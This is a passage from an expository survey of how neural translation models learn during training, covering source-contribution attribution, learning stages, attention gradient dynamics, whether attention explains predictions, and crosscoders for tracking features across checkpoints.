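They chose α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative inputs and gives the three inputs shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Setting both α and β to ½ gives shares of 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. If the first two inputs came from the source and the third from the prefix, switching to these settings would lower the source's share from 1 to 0.5 without any change in the model.

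Voita and colleagues tried the second setting and rejected it because the heatmaps didn't look reasonable. That is a weak basis for such an influential choice, so a source contribution of 0.8 means little on its own. In her article *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, Voita says she cares mainly about how the patterns change, not the absolute values. Comparing checkpoints under one fixed rule is a more defensible use of the method, although a different rule could still change the shape of a trajectory.

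Because the measure is a share, it can also fall when the source adds as much to the score as before. Suppose a token's score rises from 4 at one checkpoint to 8 at a later one, with 2 coming from the source each time. The source contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.25 only because the prefix adds more.

### How widely the contributions are spread

Two predictions can have the same source contribution but use the source differently. One may depend almost entirely on a single word, and the other on the whole sentence. Voita and colleagues measure this difference with entropy. They first rescale the source tokens' shares to add up to 1, which turns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The entropy is

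−(0.625 ln 0.625 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.125 ln 0.125) ≈ 0.90.

Three equal shares would give the maximum entropy, ln 3, or about 1.10. If the shares were 0.72, 0.04 and 0.04, the source contribution would still be 0.8, but the entropy would be 0.39. The same calculation on the prefix tokens shows how widely the model draws on what it has already generated.

Sentence length affects both measures. More tokens allow a higher entropy, and the source contribution usually falls as a translation gets longer, dropping especially sharply at the token that ends the sentence. Voita and colleagues therefore averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs that all had the same source length and the same target length, such as 20 and 23 tokens. If each checkpoint generated its own translations instead, a change in their length could be mistaken for a change in how the model uses the source.

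### Random prefixes and hallucination

A translation model hallucinates when it writes fluent text unrelated to the source. One suspected cause is that the prefix, the target-language text already written, outweighs the source. To simulate this, Voita and colleagues took an encoder-decoder Transformer trained on 1 million English–French sentence pairs and gave it a source sentence together with the beginning of an unrelated target-language sentence. The source contribution dropped at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was only one token long, so the model did not recover by ignoring the prefix and returning to the source. The entropy of the source contributions was also high.

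The source text contributed more when the prefix came from the model's own translations than when it came from human reference translations. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's translations are simpler and easier to continue.

They then changed the training to see whether the measure responded as expected. Teacher forcing exposes a model only to correct prefixes, so they fine-tuned one model with minimum risk training, which scores the model's own complete translations. Given random prefixes, this model had the highest source contribution of all those tested. Replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones during training also made a model rely more on the source. Replacing source tokens instead made the model rely less on the source when the prefix was random.

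These experiments are the best support for the measure. If training makes one input less reliable, we would expect the model to depend more on the other, and the source contribution changed as expected each time. It was also generally higher in models trained on more data, with training sets ranging from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs.

### A fall, a rise and a plateau

Voita and colleagues followed the model trained on 1 million pairs for about 57,000 batches. At first, the source contribution fell, and both the source and prefix contributions became concentrated on fewer tokens. Then the model began to rely more on the source and draw on more tokens from both the source and the prefix. In the last and longest stage, the source contribution drifted down slightly, and the prefix contributions became slightly more concentrated. The total source and prefix contributions were already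 close to their final values by about 20,000 batches.

The learning rate rose during the first 16,000 batches and then declined, so the shares settled soon after it peaked. This run alone can't show whether the learning rate schedule determined that timing.

The measurements also could not show what the model was learning at each stage. Voita's article describes an initial guess that the model learned simple patterns, such as word-by-word translation, while the entropy was falling, and more complicated ones once it began to rise. Checking this required looking at the translations.

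### Scoring fluency, accuracy and word order separately

Statistical translation systems, which preceded neural ones, had separate components for producing fluent text, translating words and changing the word order. A neural network learns all three in one training run, so Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, scored each ability separately at successive checkpoints. They trained an encoder-decoder Transformer, an LSTM and a decoder-only Transformer. They used 5.8 million English–German and 2.5 million English–Russian sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition.

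They measured fluency by scoring the translations with n-gram models of the target language, using sequences of two to five words. These models don't use the source text, so a fluent but wrong translation can score well. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which rates on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. They also measured how often the translation model ranked the correct next token first, separately for common and rare tokens.

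For word order, they used two scores, both of which start by matching each word in the translation to a source word. "A red car stops" becomes "Une voiture rouge s'arrête" in French, so the translated words correspond to source words 1, 3, 2 and 4. The Kendall tau distance counts the pairs of words that have changed places. Four words form six pairs, and only "red" and "car" have swapped, which gives

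1 / 6 ≈ 0.17.

The fuzzy reordering score counts chunks, which are stretches of the translation that follow the source order without a jump. If C is the number of chunks and M the number of words, the score is

1 − (C − 1) / (M − 1).

The French sentence has four chunks of one word each, so it scores 0. A higher score means the translation follows the source order more closely, whereas a higher Kendall tau distance means more reordering.

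| Order of the source words in the translation | Kendall tau distance | Fuzzy reordering score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 4 1 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 3 2 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two scores differ on the second and third rows. Moving a phrase as a block puts many pairs of words out of order but creates few jumps, while swapping two neighbours does the opposite. A trend that appears in both scores is therefore more convincing. Neither score is very informative very early in training, when the output is too loosely related to the source to match their words reliably.

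### What the translations show at each stage

During the first 500 training steps, the translation model in Voita's article produced only the ten most frequent tokens. The article follows the English sentence "six months of construction works, that's brutal" as the model learns to translate it into German. The model first repeated the most common token, then a common pair and a common three-word sequence, and then joined frequent phrases. Words related to the source appeared only after that.

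The n-gram scores at this stage rose well above those of human translations because the network was producing almost only common phrases, which n-gram models score highest. The high scores therefore did not indicate good German. For part of this period, the two-word model gave the highest score and the five-word model the lowest, so the output was plausible only over short stretches. Language models that are not trained to translate go through a similar progression.

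In the second stage, translation quality rose quickly, and BLEU reached a good level by 20,000 steps. Accuracy improved more slowly on rare tokens than on common ones. By the end of this stage, the translations were nearly word-by-word.

The third stage barely shows in BLEU, which rose by only 0.4 between steps 40,000 and 80,000, but the word order kept changing. In one English–Russian example, the model first left a phrase at the end of the sentence and later moved it to the beginning, where it sounds more natural in Russian. BLEU is poorly suited to detecting such a change because moving a six-word phrase as a unit changes only the word sequences that cross its edges.

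Voita matches these stages to the earlier measurements. The source contribution falls while the model learns frequent target phrases, rises as the model begins to translate, and changes little while it refines the word order. The attribution scores had shown that the model was changing, but her first guess about what it was learning was partly wrong. The model was learning common phrases when the entropy fell, and it developed word-by-word translation in the next stage, as the entropy rose.

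The two sets of measurements show the same order but not necessarily the same timing. The attribution results above come from an English–French model trained on 1 million pairs, so its batch numbers can't be applied to the English–German and English–Russian runs.

### The same order in decoder-only and LSTM models

Voita and colleagues found the same order of learning in several models and in both language pairs. A decoder-only model, which has no separate encoder or cross-attention, also learned in this order, so the order can't depend on those components. An LSTM did too, so the Transformer design is unlikely to be responsible.

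But all three models learned the same task from pairs of sentences, and a model can lower its loss early on by predicting common target words without using the source. A large language model learns mostly from ordinary text, so the decoder-only result doesn't show that such a model would learn to translate in the same order.

### Using an unfinished model as the teacher

The late changes in word order proved useful in training non-autoregressive translation models, which write all the words of a translation at once. This is fast, but the model has to choose each word without knowing the others. Developers usually train these models on translations written by an ordinary model, called the teacher, because its translations are more regular than human ones.

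The usual teacher is a fully trained model, here one trained for 200,000 steps. After 40,000 steps, the same model's BLEU score was not much lower, and its translations followed the source order much more closely. When Voita and colleagues used earlier checkpoints like this one as teachers, a basic non-autoregressive model gained more than 1 BLEU point.

This shows that the third stage changes the translations enough to affect another model, even though the teacher's BLEU barely changes. Word order alone may not have produced the gain, since translations from an earlier checkpoint may also be simpler in other ways, such as their vocabulary. To isolate word order, a researcher could train two students on the same words arranged in different orders.

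### A second way to measure source contribution

The first method depends heavily on its rules, so a different method is useful. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) introduced ALTI+ in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. It calculates each input vector's contribution to the output of an attention layer. Apart from some constant terms, that output is a sum of transformed input vectors, and ALTI+ gives the largest share to the transformed vector closest to that sum.

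For example, suppose the source supplies the vector (3, 0) and the prefix supplies (0, 1), so the output is (3, 1). ALTI+ measures the distance between two vectors by adding up the absolute differences between their coordinates, so the source vector is 1 away from the output and the prefix vector is 3 away. It then subtracts each distance from the size of the output, which is 3 + 1 = 4. This leaves 3 for the source and 1 for the prefix, or shares of 0.75 and 0.25. To find the contribution of each input token, ALTI+ multiplies such shares along each path from that token through the network and adds up the products.

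ALTI+ stops at the last decoder layer, before the model turns that layer's output into vocabulary scores. Unlike the first method, it doesn't start from the predicted token, so it can't show why the model scored one word higher than another.

Ferrando and colleagues tested a measure of source contribution on hallucinations, which they induced by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix of a German–English model. They counted a translation as a hallucination only if it scored at least 20 BLEU without the inserted token and no more than 3 with it. The model largely ignored the source in these cases. In a multilingual model with 418 million parameters, the source contribution was also much lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than in the opposite direction. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that a prefix in a language with little training data affects the model much as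 a corrupted prefix does, but they say this needs more research.

### Why the source contribution falls at first

Alastruey, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2024), in *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation*, propose that the first stage occurs because an untrained encoder produces vectors of little use, so the decoder does better to rely on the prefix until the encoder has improved. If they are right, the first stage need not mean that a model has to learn the target language before it can translate.

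They used ALTI+ to compare three encoder-decoder models on English–German data. One translated written text, and the other two translated speech directly into German text. One of the speech models started with an encoder already trained on speech recognition, and the other started with an encoder with random weights. They saved a checkpoint every 100 updates for the first 10,000, and every 1,000 after that.

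The text model went through the same three stages that Voita and colleagues had found, and its source contribution became stable after about 6,000 updates. The fall and rise appeared here under a different attribution method, which is good evidence that they aren't an artefact of the first method's rules. The speech model trained from scratch also went through all three stages, but took about 30,000 updates. The model with the pretrained encoder skipped the first stage, used the source from the beginning and became stable after about 6,000 updates.

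The comparison between the two speech models is persuasive because both decoders started from random weights and had to learn German from scratch, yet only the model with an untrained encoder began to rely less on the source. The comparison also reduces the doubt about the learning rate. Both models had the same schedule, with a warmup of 10,000 updates, so it can't explain why one took five times as long as the other.

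However, the result doesn't rule out an early period of language modelling, because Alastruey and colleagues measured source contribution and BLEU but not n-gram scores. The model with the pretrained encoder may also have begun by producing frequent German phrases while its use of the source was already increasing.

### Forcing a model to use the source earlier

The source contribution of the speech model trained from scratch never reached the level of about 65% at which the other two settled. Alastruey and colleagues think that the decoder had come to rely on the prefix by the time the encoder was useful. To prevent this, they changed the point in each decoder layer where the output of cross-attention joins the information from the prefix. A standard Transformer simply adds the two vectors. The modified model first normalises both to the same size and then weights them:

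output = 0.65 × cross-attention + 0.35 × prefix information

| Model trained on speech | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | 22.4 | 27.3 | 32.3 |
| From scratch | 20.4 | 26.3 | 30.9 |
| From scratch, with the modified sum | 22.2 | 27.2 | 32.4 |

The modification nearly closed the gap in BLEU for all three target languages. It made no difference to the text model or to the speech model with a pretrained encoder, as we would expect if it helps only where the encoder is slow to become useful.

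This is stronger evidence than the trajectories alone because the researchers intervened in training, but it doesn't prove their explanation. Normalising the two vectors and weighting them equally raised the German score from 20.4 to 21.6, two thirds of the full gain. The result fits the hypothesis because equal weighting guarantees the source a substantial share, but normalisation can help training for other reasons. Alastruey and colleagues report the modified model's translation quality but not how its source contribution changed during training. Measuring that trajectory would show whether the model began to use the source earlier.

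### Training without translated sentences

Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, looked for the stages in encoder-decoder models trained with few or no human translations. The models translated between English and either French, Gujarati or Kazakh. Some learned only from unpaired text in each language, partly by translating it and learning to recover the original. Others had between 22,000 and 23 million translated sentence pairs.

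They conclude that the stages exist whatever the level of supervision, but their source contribution results support this only in part. In the French and Kazakh models, the source contribution fell at the very beginning, as in the first stage, but then mostly stayed level or declined slightly, without the rise that marks the second stage. The Gujarati models showed different patterns, but none scored above 3 BLEU at convergence, so they translated too poorly to be used to determine when translation is learned. The word-order results also varied between languages and training methods.

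These models showed the early fall even though their encoders were pretrained, whereas in the speech experiment a pretrained encoder prevented it. The kind of pretraining may explain the difference. The speech encoder had already learned to produce vectors that a decoder could turn into a transcript, while Tourni and Wijaya's encoders had learned to fill in missing words and had never supplied information to a decoder. If so, a model can skip the first stage only when its encoder already produces vectors that a decoder can use.

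### Copying before translating in a language model

The two studies by Voita and colleagues used models that are small by today's standards. The English–French model had six encoder and six decoder layers, 512-dimensional vectors, and fewer than 100 million weights. In the closest test on a larger model, *Copy First, Translate Later*, Hedderich (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on nine languages and saved closely spaced checkpoints. Hedderich tested the model on translating single words, analyzed its components, and ran experiments that disabled some of its parameters.

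The model learned to translate in two phases. At first, it mostly copied words or relied on surface similarities between languages while acquiring basic linguistic abilities. It then developed more general translation mechanisms and refined its copying.

As in the earlier results, a simple strategy comes before real translation. But the translation models began with common target words unrelated to the source, whereas copying depends entirely on the source. The training text probably explains the difference. Words often recur within an ordinary document, so copying earlier words helps a language model predict the next one. Copying rarely helps in a translation corpus, because most target words don't appear in the source.

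Source contribution may not distinguish copying from translation. A model that answers "dog" when asked for the French word for "dog" is using the source, and its source contribution could be as high as that of a model that answers "chien". Researchers therefore also need to score the output and count copied words separately from translated ones.

*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) examined which attention heads mattered most for English–Chinese translation in LLaMA-2-7B, a decoder-only model. These heads changed considerably after continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens but very little after fine-tuning on translation examples. This indirect evidence suggests studying pretraining to learn how translation mechanisms form, but comparing the model before and after further training can't show the order in which they form.

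No published study appears to have traced source contribution through the pretraining of a large language model. Researchers would have to decide which part of the prompt counts as the source, a decision that doesn't arise in a translation system. A prompt such as "Translate into French: The man sleeps" contains both an instruction and a source sentence, and it may also include worked examples. If the whole prompt counts as source, the source contribution could rise just because the model has learned to follow the instruction. Measuring separate shares for the instruction, the examples, the source sentence and the target prefix would avoid this.

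## How the decoder learns where to attend in the source

To write "dort", the decoder must both rely on the source and pick out "sleeps" from the rest of the sentence. Untrained cross-attention has no way to pick out the right word.

### Nearly equal weights at the start

Before training, the parameters that produce the attention scores are random and usually small, so the scores for different source words are close together. For example, scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 become attention weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The decoder therefore receives roughly the average of the source vectors. This average carries some information about which words the sentence contains, but not about which to translate next.

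Training changes this through the gradient. For three source words, the decoder receives

c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + a₃h₃,

where aᵢ is the attention weight on word i and hᵢ is its source vector. (In a Transformer, each head first multiplies the encoder's vector by a weight matrix.) Let vᵢ be the rate at which the loss falls if the decoder takes slightly more of hᵢ. A high vᵢ means that source vector i supports the correct output word.

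The attention weights always add up to 1, so raising one score takes weight from the other words. If score i rises slightly, aᵢ grows at the rate aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), and every other weight aⱼ shrinks at the rate aᵢaⱼ. To find the effect on the loss, multiply each of these changes by the matching v and add them up:

aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)vᵢ − (the sum of aᵢaⱼvⱼ over the other words) = aᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)

Here v̄ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ is the attention-weighted mean of v. Gradient descent changes each score in proportion to its gradient, so a score rises if its word supports the output more than the current average does.

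Suppose the weights are all ⅓ and v = (2, 0.5, 0.5). The mean is 1, and with a learning rate of 1 the scores change by

⅓ × (2 − 1) ≈ +0.33 and ⅓ × (0.5 − 1) ≈ −0.17 for each of the other two.

The new weights are about 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27. If v stays the same, the next step raises the first score by 0.37, slightly more than before. The increase is largest when the first weight is 0.5 and then shrinks, down to 0.14 at a weight of 0.9. It is also small at very low weights, only 0.015 at a weight of 0.01, so a head that has almost stopped attending to the right word recovers slowly.

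If v = (2, 2, 2), the mean is also 2 and every difference is zero, so attention doesn't change, even though all three words support the output strongly. Attention can't start to concentrate until the source words differ in how much they help.

In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same rule with the opposite sign convention. They add that the gradient also changes each source vector in proportion to the attention it receives. A word that already gets more attention is therefore corrected more, which raises its v and attracts still more attention. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) compares the rule to reinforcement learning, in which an action becomes more likely if its reward exceeds the current average.

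The rule assumes that training can adjust each score freely. In practice, training adjusts weight matrices that produce the scores for every sentence, so a change that helps one sentence may harm another.

### Word translation before attention

Attention doesn't change while v is equal for all source words, so something else must first make v differ between them. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, propose that this is knowledge of how to translate individual words. They suggest that the model learns from co-occurrence that "sleeps" goes with "dort" while its attention is still uniform, and attention then moves to "sleeps" whenever "dort" is the correct output.

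Three sentence pairs are enough to show how co-occurrence can teach this:

- "The man sleeps" / "L'homme dort"
- "The man eats" / "L'homme mange"
- "The dog sleeps" / "Le chien dort"

Each source word gets a credit of ⅓ for every target token in its sentence, because the token could be a translation of any of the three source words. Dividing a word's credit for "dort" by its total credit estimates how likely the word is to translate as "dort".

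| Source word | Credit for "dort" | Total credit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ⅔ | 3 | 0.22 |
| man | ⅓ | 2 | 0.17 |
| sleeps | ⅔ | 2 | 0.33 |

"The" appears with "dort" as often as "sleeps" does, but it also appears with all the other words. Comparing these co-occurrences is the first step of IBM Model 1, a 1993 statistical method for matching words between languages. Li (2022) explains in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* that the method starts by treating every possible matching as equally likely, much as an untrained decoder spreads its attention evenly. Snell and colleagues show that in a simplified, very wide network with uniform attention, the initial gradient depends on the same co-occurrence statistics.

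They tested the idea on real translation data with LSTM encoder-decoder models. They trained one model with its attention frozen at uniform. Their lexical probe scored each source position by the probability that this model would give the correct word if it attended to that position alone. They then took the position a normally trained model attended to most and checked whether the probe ranked it in the top 5%. Across five datasets, it did so for 29% to 36% of output words, compared with 6% or 7% by chance.

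The frozen model can't have learned these preferences from its attention, so this is good evidence that word translation doesn't need attention to develop first. But the probe missed the top position for about two thirds of output words, which leaves much of the final attention unexplained. Agreement also rose and then fell during training, and Snell and colleagues report its peak.

### Copying that some runs fail to learn

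If attention depends on word translation, data that hides the translations should prevent it from forming. Snell and colleagues built such data from a simple task, copying the input. Every input was a permutation of the same 40 words, and so was every output. Each source word therefore co-occurred equally often with each target word, so every pair received the same credit.

Of 20 runs with different seeds, some never learned to copy, and training was slower than in the control experiment. In the control, each input was a random selection of 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, and every run succeeded. The random selection explains the difference because when a word is in the input, it is certain to be in the output, while any other particular word in the vocabulary is there only 39/59, or 66%, of the time.

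According to the paper's abstract, the model "cannot even learn" to copy the permutations, but the paper's training curves show that some runs did. Co-occurrence therefore makes attention much easier to learn but isn't strictly necessary. Random initial weights can break the tie between source words, and some evidently break it in a useful way.

This also explains why several heads help. Snell and colleagues labelled an initialisation good if a single-head model learned the task from it, and bad otherwise. They then built eight-head models from these initialisations. Models with only bad heads usually failed, but one good head was usually enough for the model to learn the task. With eight random heads, training almost always worked. If half of all initialisations were bad, all eight heads would be bad only 0.4% of the time.

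A single head can perform this task, so extra heads make the model more likely to learn it but don't expand what it can compute. In other settings, extra heads do both. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studied models that infer a linear relation from examples in their input and found that several heads did better than one because together they could compute a better estimate.

### Where the approximation breaks down

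Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes each source vector mainly describes its own word. They tested this assumption by training a model to classify 40-word sequences by whether they contained a particular keyword. Early in training under uniform attention, the keyword's position carried the strongest evidence, but after long training the last position did, because the LSTM had passed the information along. Once this happens, the lexical probe no longer shows which word a vector stands for.

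The account also assumes that attention can move wherever it would help. One experiment tested this by training the model to reorder 40 words according to a fixed random permutation, a task in which co-occurrence is as informative as in ordinary copying. The model learned to copy perfectly within 300 iterations but never learned the reordering. Learning which words correspond isn't enough if the network can't easily produce the attention pattern the task needs, and attending from left to right is much easier for LSTMs.

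Nor does attention always belong on the word with the highest probe value. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, three source vectors assign these scores to three possible output words, of which the first is correct:

| Source vector | Correct word | Wrong word A | Wrong word B | Probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | −10 | 0.007 |

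The first vector is the best of the three when used alone, but dividing attention equally between the second and third raises the probability to 0.86. The average scores are then 0, −2.5 and −2.5, because each of these two vectors gives a low score to the wrong word that the other favours. Starting from uniform attention, the gradient rule correctly moves attention towards this pair, since v is 0 for the first vector and about 0.69 for each of the others. The lexical probe is therefore only a rough substitute for v.

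None of these experiments used a Transformer. The closest theoretical support comes from *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026), which studies a one-layer Transformer that decides whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. The paper proves that the model can't reliably learn the task if only its attention or only its output layer is trained. Starting from uniform attention, one update to attention followed by full training of the output layer also fails. The model does learn the task when the output layer gets one update, then attention gets one, and then the output layer is trained further.

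The gradient rule shows why attention can't be learned first. If the output weights are zero, for example, v is zero for every symbol and the attention update is zero. The output-first order also did best in most cases in experiments on other small tasks, including regression and learning from examples in the input. The order is more credible because an LSTM experiment and a Transformer proof both support it, although the proof concerns a small classifier with no separate encoder or decoder.

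The speech experiments by Alastruey and colleagues fit the same pattern. Their model with a pretrained encoder used the source from the start, which we would expect if its source vectors already differed in useful ways. Nobody measured v or ran the lexical probe in those experiments, so the connection is an inference.

### Position and content in trained models

Word translation can't explain all attention in a finished model, because a decoder can also attend by position. To separate the two, Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, split each encoder and decoder state into three parts:

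state = position part + word part + remainder

The position part is the average state at a given place in the sequence, whatever word is there. The word part is the average, over all occurrences of a given word, of what remains after the position part is subtracted. In the models studied, the attention score is the dot product of a decoder state and an encoder state, so it splits into nine products, one for each pair of parts.

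Suppose the first two coordinates of each state hold its position part and the third holds its word part. If the decoder state is (0, 4, 0) and the encoder state for the second source word is (0, 1, 5), the score is 4. Replacing the 5 with any other number does not change the score, so the decoder attends to the second position regardless of the word there.

Aitken and colleagues found this mechanism in networks that replaced each letter with its number in the alphabet. The product of the two position parts described the attention almost completely. On a harder task, which translated commands such as "run left" into "LTURN RUN", this product still accounted for more than 77% of the largest attention scores. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, position was useless, and attention depended instead on products involving the word parts.

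English–French translation fell in between, and no single product dominated. In the recurrent network, position contributed most near the beginning of the sentence, where English and French words still roughly line up. French sentences in this dataset were about 20% longer, so the networks shifted the position-based attention towards earlier English words. The word parts acted as a dictionary. For example, the word part for "the" aligned best with the output weights for "le", "la" and "les".

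The command "run twice", which becomes "RUN RUN", shows how the two kinds of information combine. In a network without recurrence, the word part of "twice" lowered the attention score at its own position. The position just before it had the next highest score, so the decoder attended to the verb and output it again. The recurrent network instead encoded "twice" after "run" almost as if it were a second "run".

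Some of Snell and colleagues' runs probably learned to copy permutations because the decoder can attend by position. Copying only requires the decoder to attend to the first position, then the second, and so on, which a network could learn without knowing any word's translation. A network could in principle learn the fixed reordering the same way, but its positions follow no simple pattern.

Aitken and colleagues examined only trained networks, which had neither self-attention nor multiple heads. One could easily repeat their split at each checkpoint by recomputing the averages. If Snell and colleagues are right about translation, the products that involve word parts should grow soon after the lexical probe improves. If the position product grows first, the model probably starts with a rough left-to-right pattern and corrects it as it learns words.

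### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disagree about how much attention weights reveal about what a model uses. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) quotes several critics, including Jain and Wallace, who found that attention weights largely fail to meaningfully explain predictions. One of the main arguments is that researchers can alter the weights substantially without changing a model's output. Other researchers have trained accurate classifiers that attend to irrelevant words.

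Snell and colleagues' account explains part of this dispute. The training objective doesn't require attention to fall on important words, so a model can be accurate and still have misleading attention. In ordinary training, however, attention increases on words that already influence the output, so we should expect attention and importance to be correlated in most models, but not to match.

In translation, the disagreement partly comes from expecting attention to match words with their translations. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a German–English Transformer and found that many output words attended mainly to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark. These cases count as errors when attention is judged as word matching, and they made up 61% of all errors in the layer that matched words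 best.

When the decoder attended to the end-of-sentence token, the vector it received had a length of almost zero, so it took almost nothing from the source and relied on the target prefix instead. This happened, for example, at "gentlemen" after "ladies and", where the source has little to add. The token used this way varied with the seed, and in one of five runs it was the final punctuation mark. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that cross-attention is well suited to explaining translation models, since even its apparent errors show how the model balances source and prefix.

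Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the attention weights were misleading until they also measured the vectors' lengths. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.1. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length also improves word matching. Li lists an alignment error rate of 32.6% for plain attention in a German–English Transformer and 25.0% for a method that includes the lengths. GIZA++, an older statistical program, reached 18.7%.

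The best recent test on speech, *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), compared cross-attention with saliency maps made by repeatedly hiding parts of the audio and recording how the predictions changed. It covered encoder-decoder models with 125 million to 878 million parameters on transcription and translation in English and Italian. Cross-attention averaged over heads and layers correlated with input saliency at 0.49 to 0.63, while individual heads correlated less strongly.

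One possible reason is that the encoder mixes information between positions before the decoder attends to them. Papi and colleagues therefore also hid parts of the encoder's output, and the correlation rose only to between 0.52 and 0.75. They describe these figures as the share of relevance that attention captures, which overstates the match, because a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 36% of the variance. Saliency maps are also estimates, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the maps.

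Even so, engineers rely on cross-attention. *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* (2026) uses it to decide when a live translation system should write its next word. If attention is concentrated on the latest audio, the system waits for more. Here attention only has to be a good enough signal of when to wait, which is easier to check than whether it explains a prediction.

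Attention can form a diagonal pattern from position alone, as it did in Aitken and colleagues' networks, so a diagonal is not enough to show that a model has learned to match words by meaning. *TG-ASR* (2026) describes a speech recogniser for Taiwanese Hokkien that also receives a Mandarin translation, and presents a diagonal pattern from one utterance as "compelling visual proof" that the model matches words across the two languages. Changing the order of the Mandarin words would be a better test, because attention based on meaning should follow the words to their new positions.

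Some newer speech models match audio to text in the encoder, before the decoder is involved, so a study that measured only cross-attention would miss it. In *Progressive Alignment Objectives for Aligner-Encoder based ASR* (2026), the match appears in the encoder's self-attention. It is absent at layers 11 and 12 and sharp by layer 14.

Cross-attention is much faster to compute than saliency maps, which is a large advantage when studying many checkpoints. On Papi and colleagues' smallest model, generating the transcripts with their attention weights took about 2.5 minutes, while saliency maps took roughly 27 hours. For fifty checkpoints, attention weights would take about two hours and saliency maps eight weeks. A sensible compromise is to record attention weights and vector lengths at every checkpoint and compute saliency at a few. The lengths are essential because the end-of-sentence vector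 presumably shrinks during training, so the same attention weight on it can mean heavy use of the source early on and almost none later.

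## Following individual features through training

Attention weights show which source vectors the decoder draws on, but not what those vectors represent. A probe tests for one property that a researcher picked in advance, such as tense. Sparse dictionaries split a representation into thousands of features without using labels, so they can reveal properties that nobody thought to test for. When studying training, it is difficult to recognise the same feature at two checkpoints.

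### The correspondence problem

A layer with 2,048 dimensions can represent more than 2,048 properties if only a few of them occur at once, because their directions can overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

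f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the decoder matrix D is the direction dᵢ of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on the token. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term, an L1 penalty, increases with every active feature, so the autoencoder rebuilds each vector from as few features as it can. A researcher then names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

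Feature numbers are arbitrary, so feature 812 may respond to plural nouns in a dictionary trained on step 1,000 and to commas in one trained on step 2,000. Matching features by direction is also unreliable, because dictionaries differ even when the model doesn't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same Llama-3-8B activations shared only about 30% of their features. If a plural-noun feature has no match at the next checkpoint, the model may have lost it, or the new dictionary may have divided the activations differently.

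### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. Each checkpoint t processes the same token and produces its own activation xₜ. The crosscoder combines these activations into one list of feature strengths, then rebuilds each activation separately:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₜ = Dₜf + bₜ

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and the penalties over all checkpoints:

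Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖

Feature i has one strength per token but a separate decoder vector dᵢₜ at each checkpoint. If the feature helps reconstruct only the activations from later checkpoints, a long decoder vector at an early checkpoint would increase both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. The lengths, or norms, of the decoder vectors across checkpoints form the feature's trajectory.

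Suppose a feature has a decoder norm of 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 0.8 at a late one. Its relative decoder norm is

0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8,

so 80% of its norm is late. A feature that was equally strong at both checkpoints would score 0.5, and one that existed only at the late checkpoint would score 1.

The norm of a feature's vector measures how much the feature contributes to rebuilding the activations. It doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, which depends on what later layers extract. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) represent this extraction as a readout vector, whose dot product with the feature's vector gives the signal that later layers receive. Suppose the feature's vector is (0.2, 0) early in training and (0, 0.8) late in training, while the readout vector stays at (1, 0). The signal falls from 0.2 to 0 even though the norm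 quadruples. Masip and colleagues propose that this mismatch is one way a network can forget a task while still representing what the task requires. They developed the idea with a toy model and an image classifier.

A feature's norm can also grow because all the activations in the layer grow. If training makes every activation four times as long, the norm of an otherwise unchanged feature will also go from 0.2 to 0.8. Researchers therefore need to put the activations on a common scale before comparing norms.

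### Which features help with subject–verb agreement

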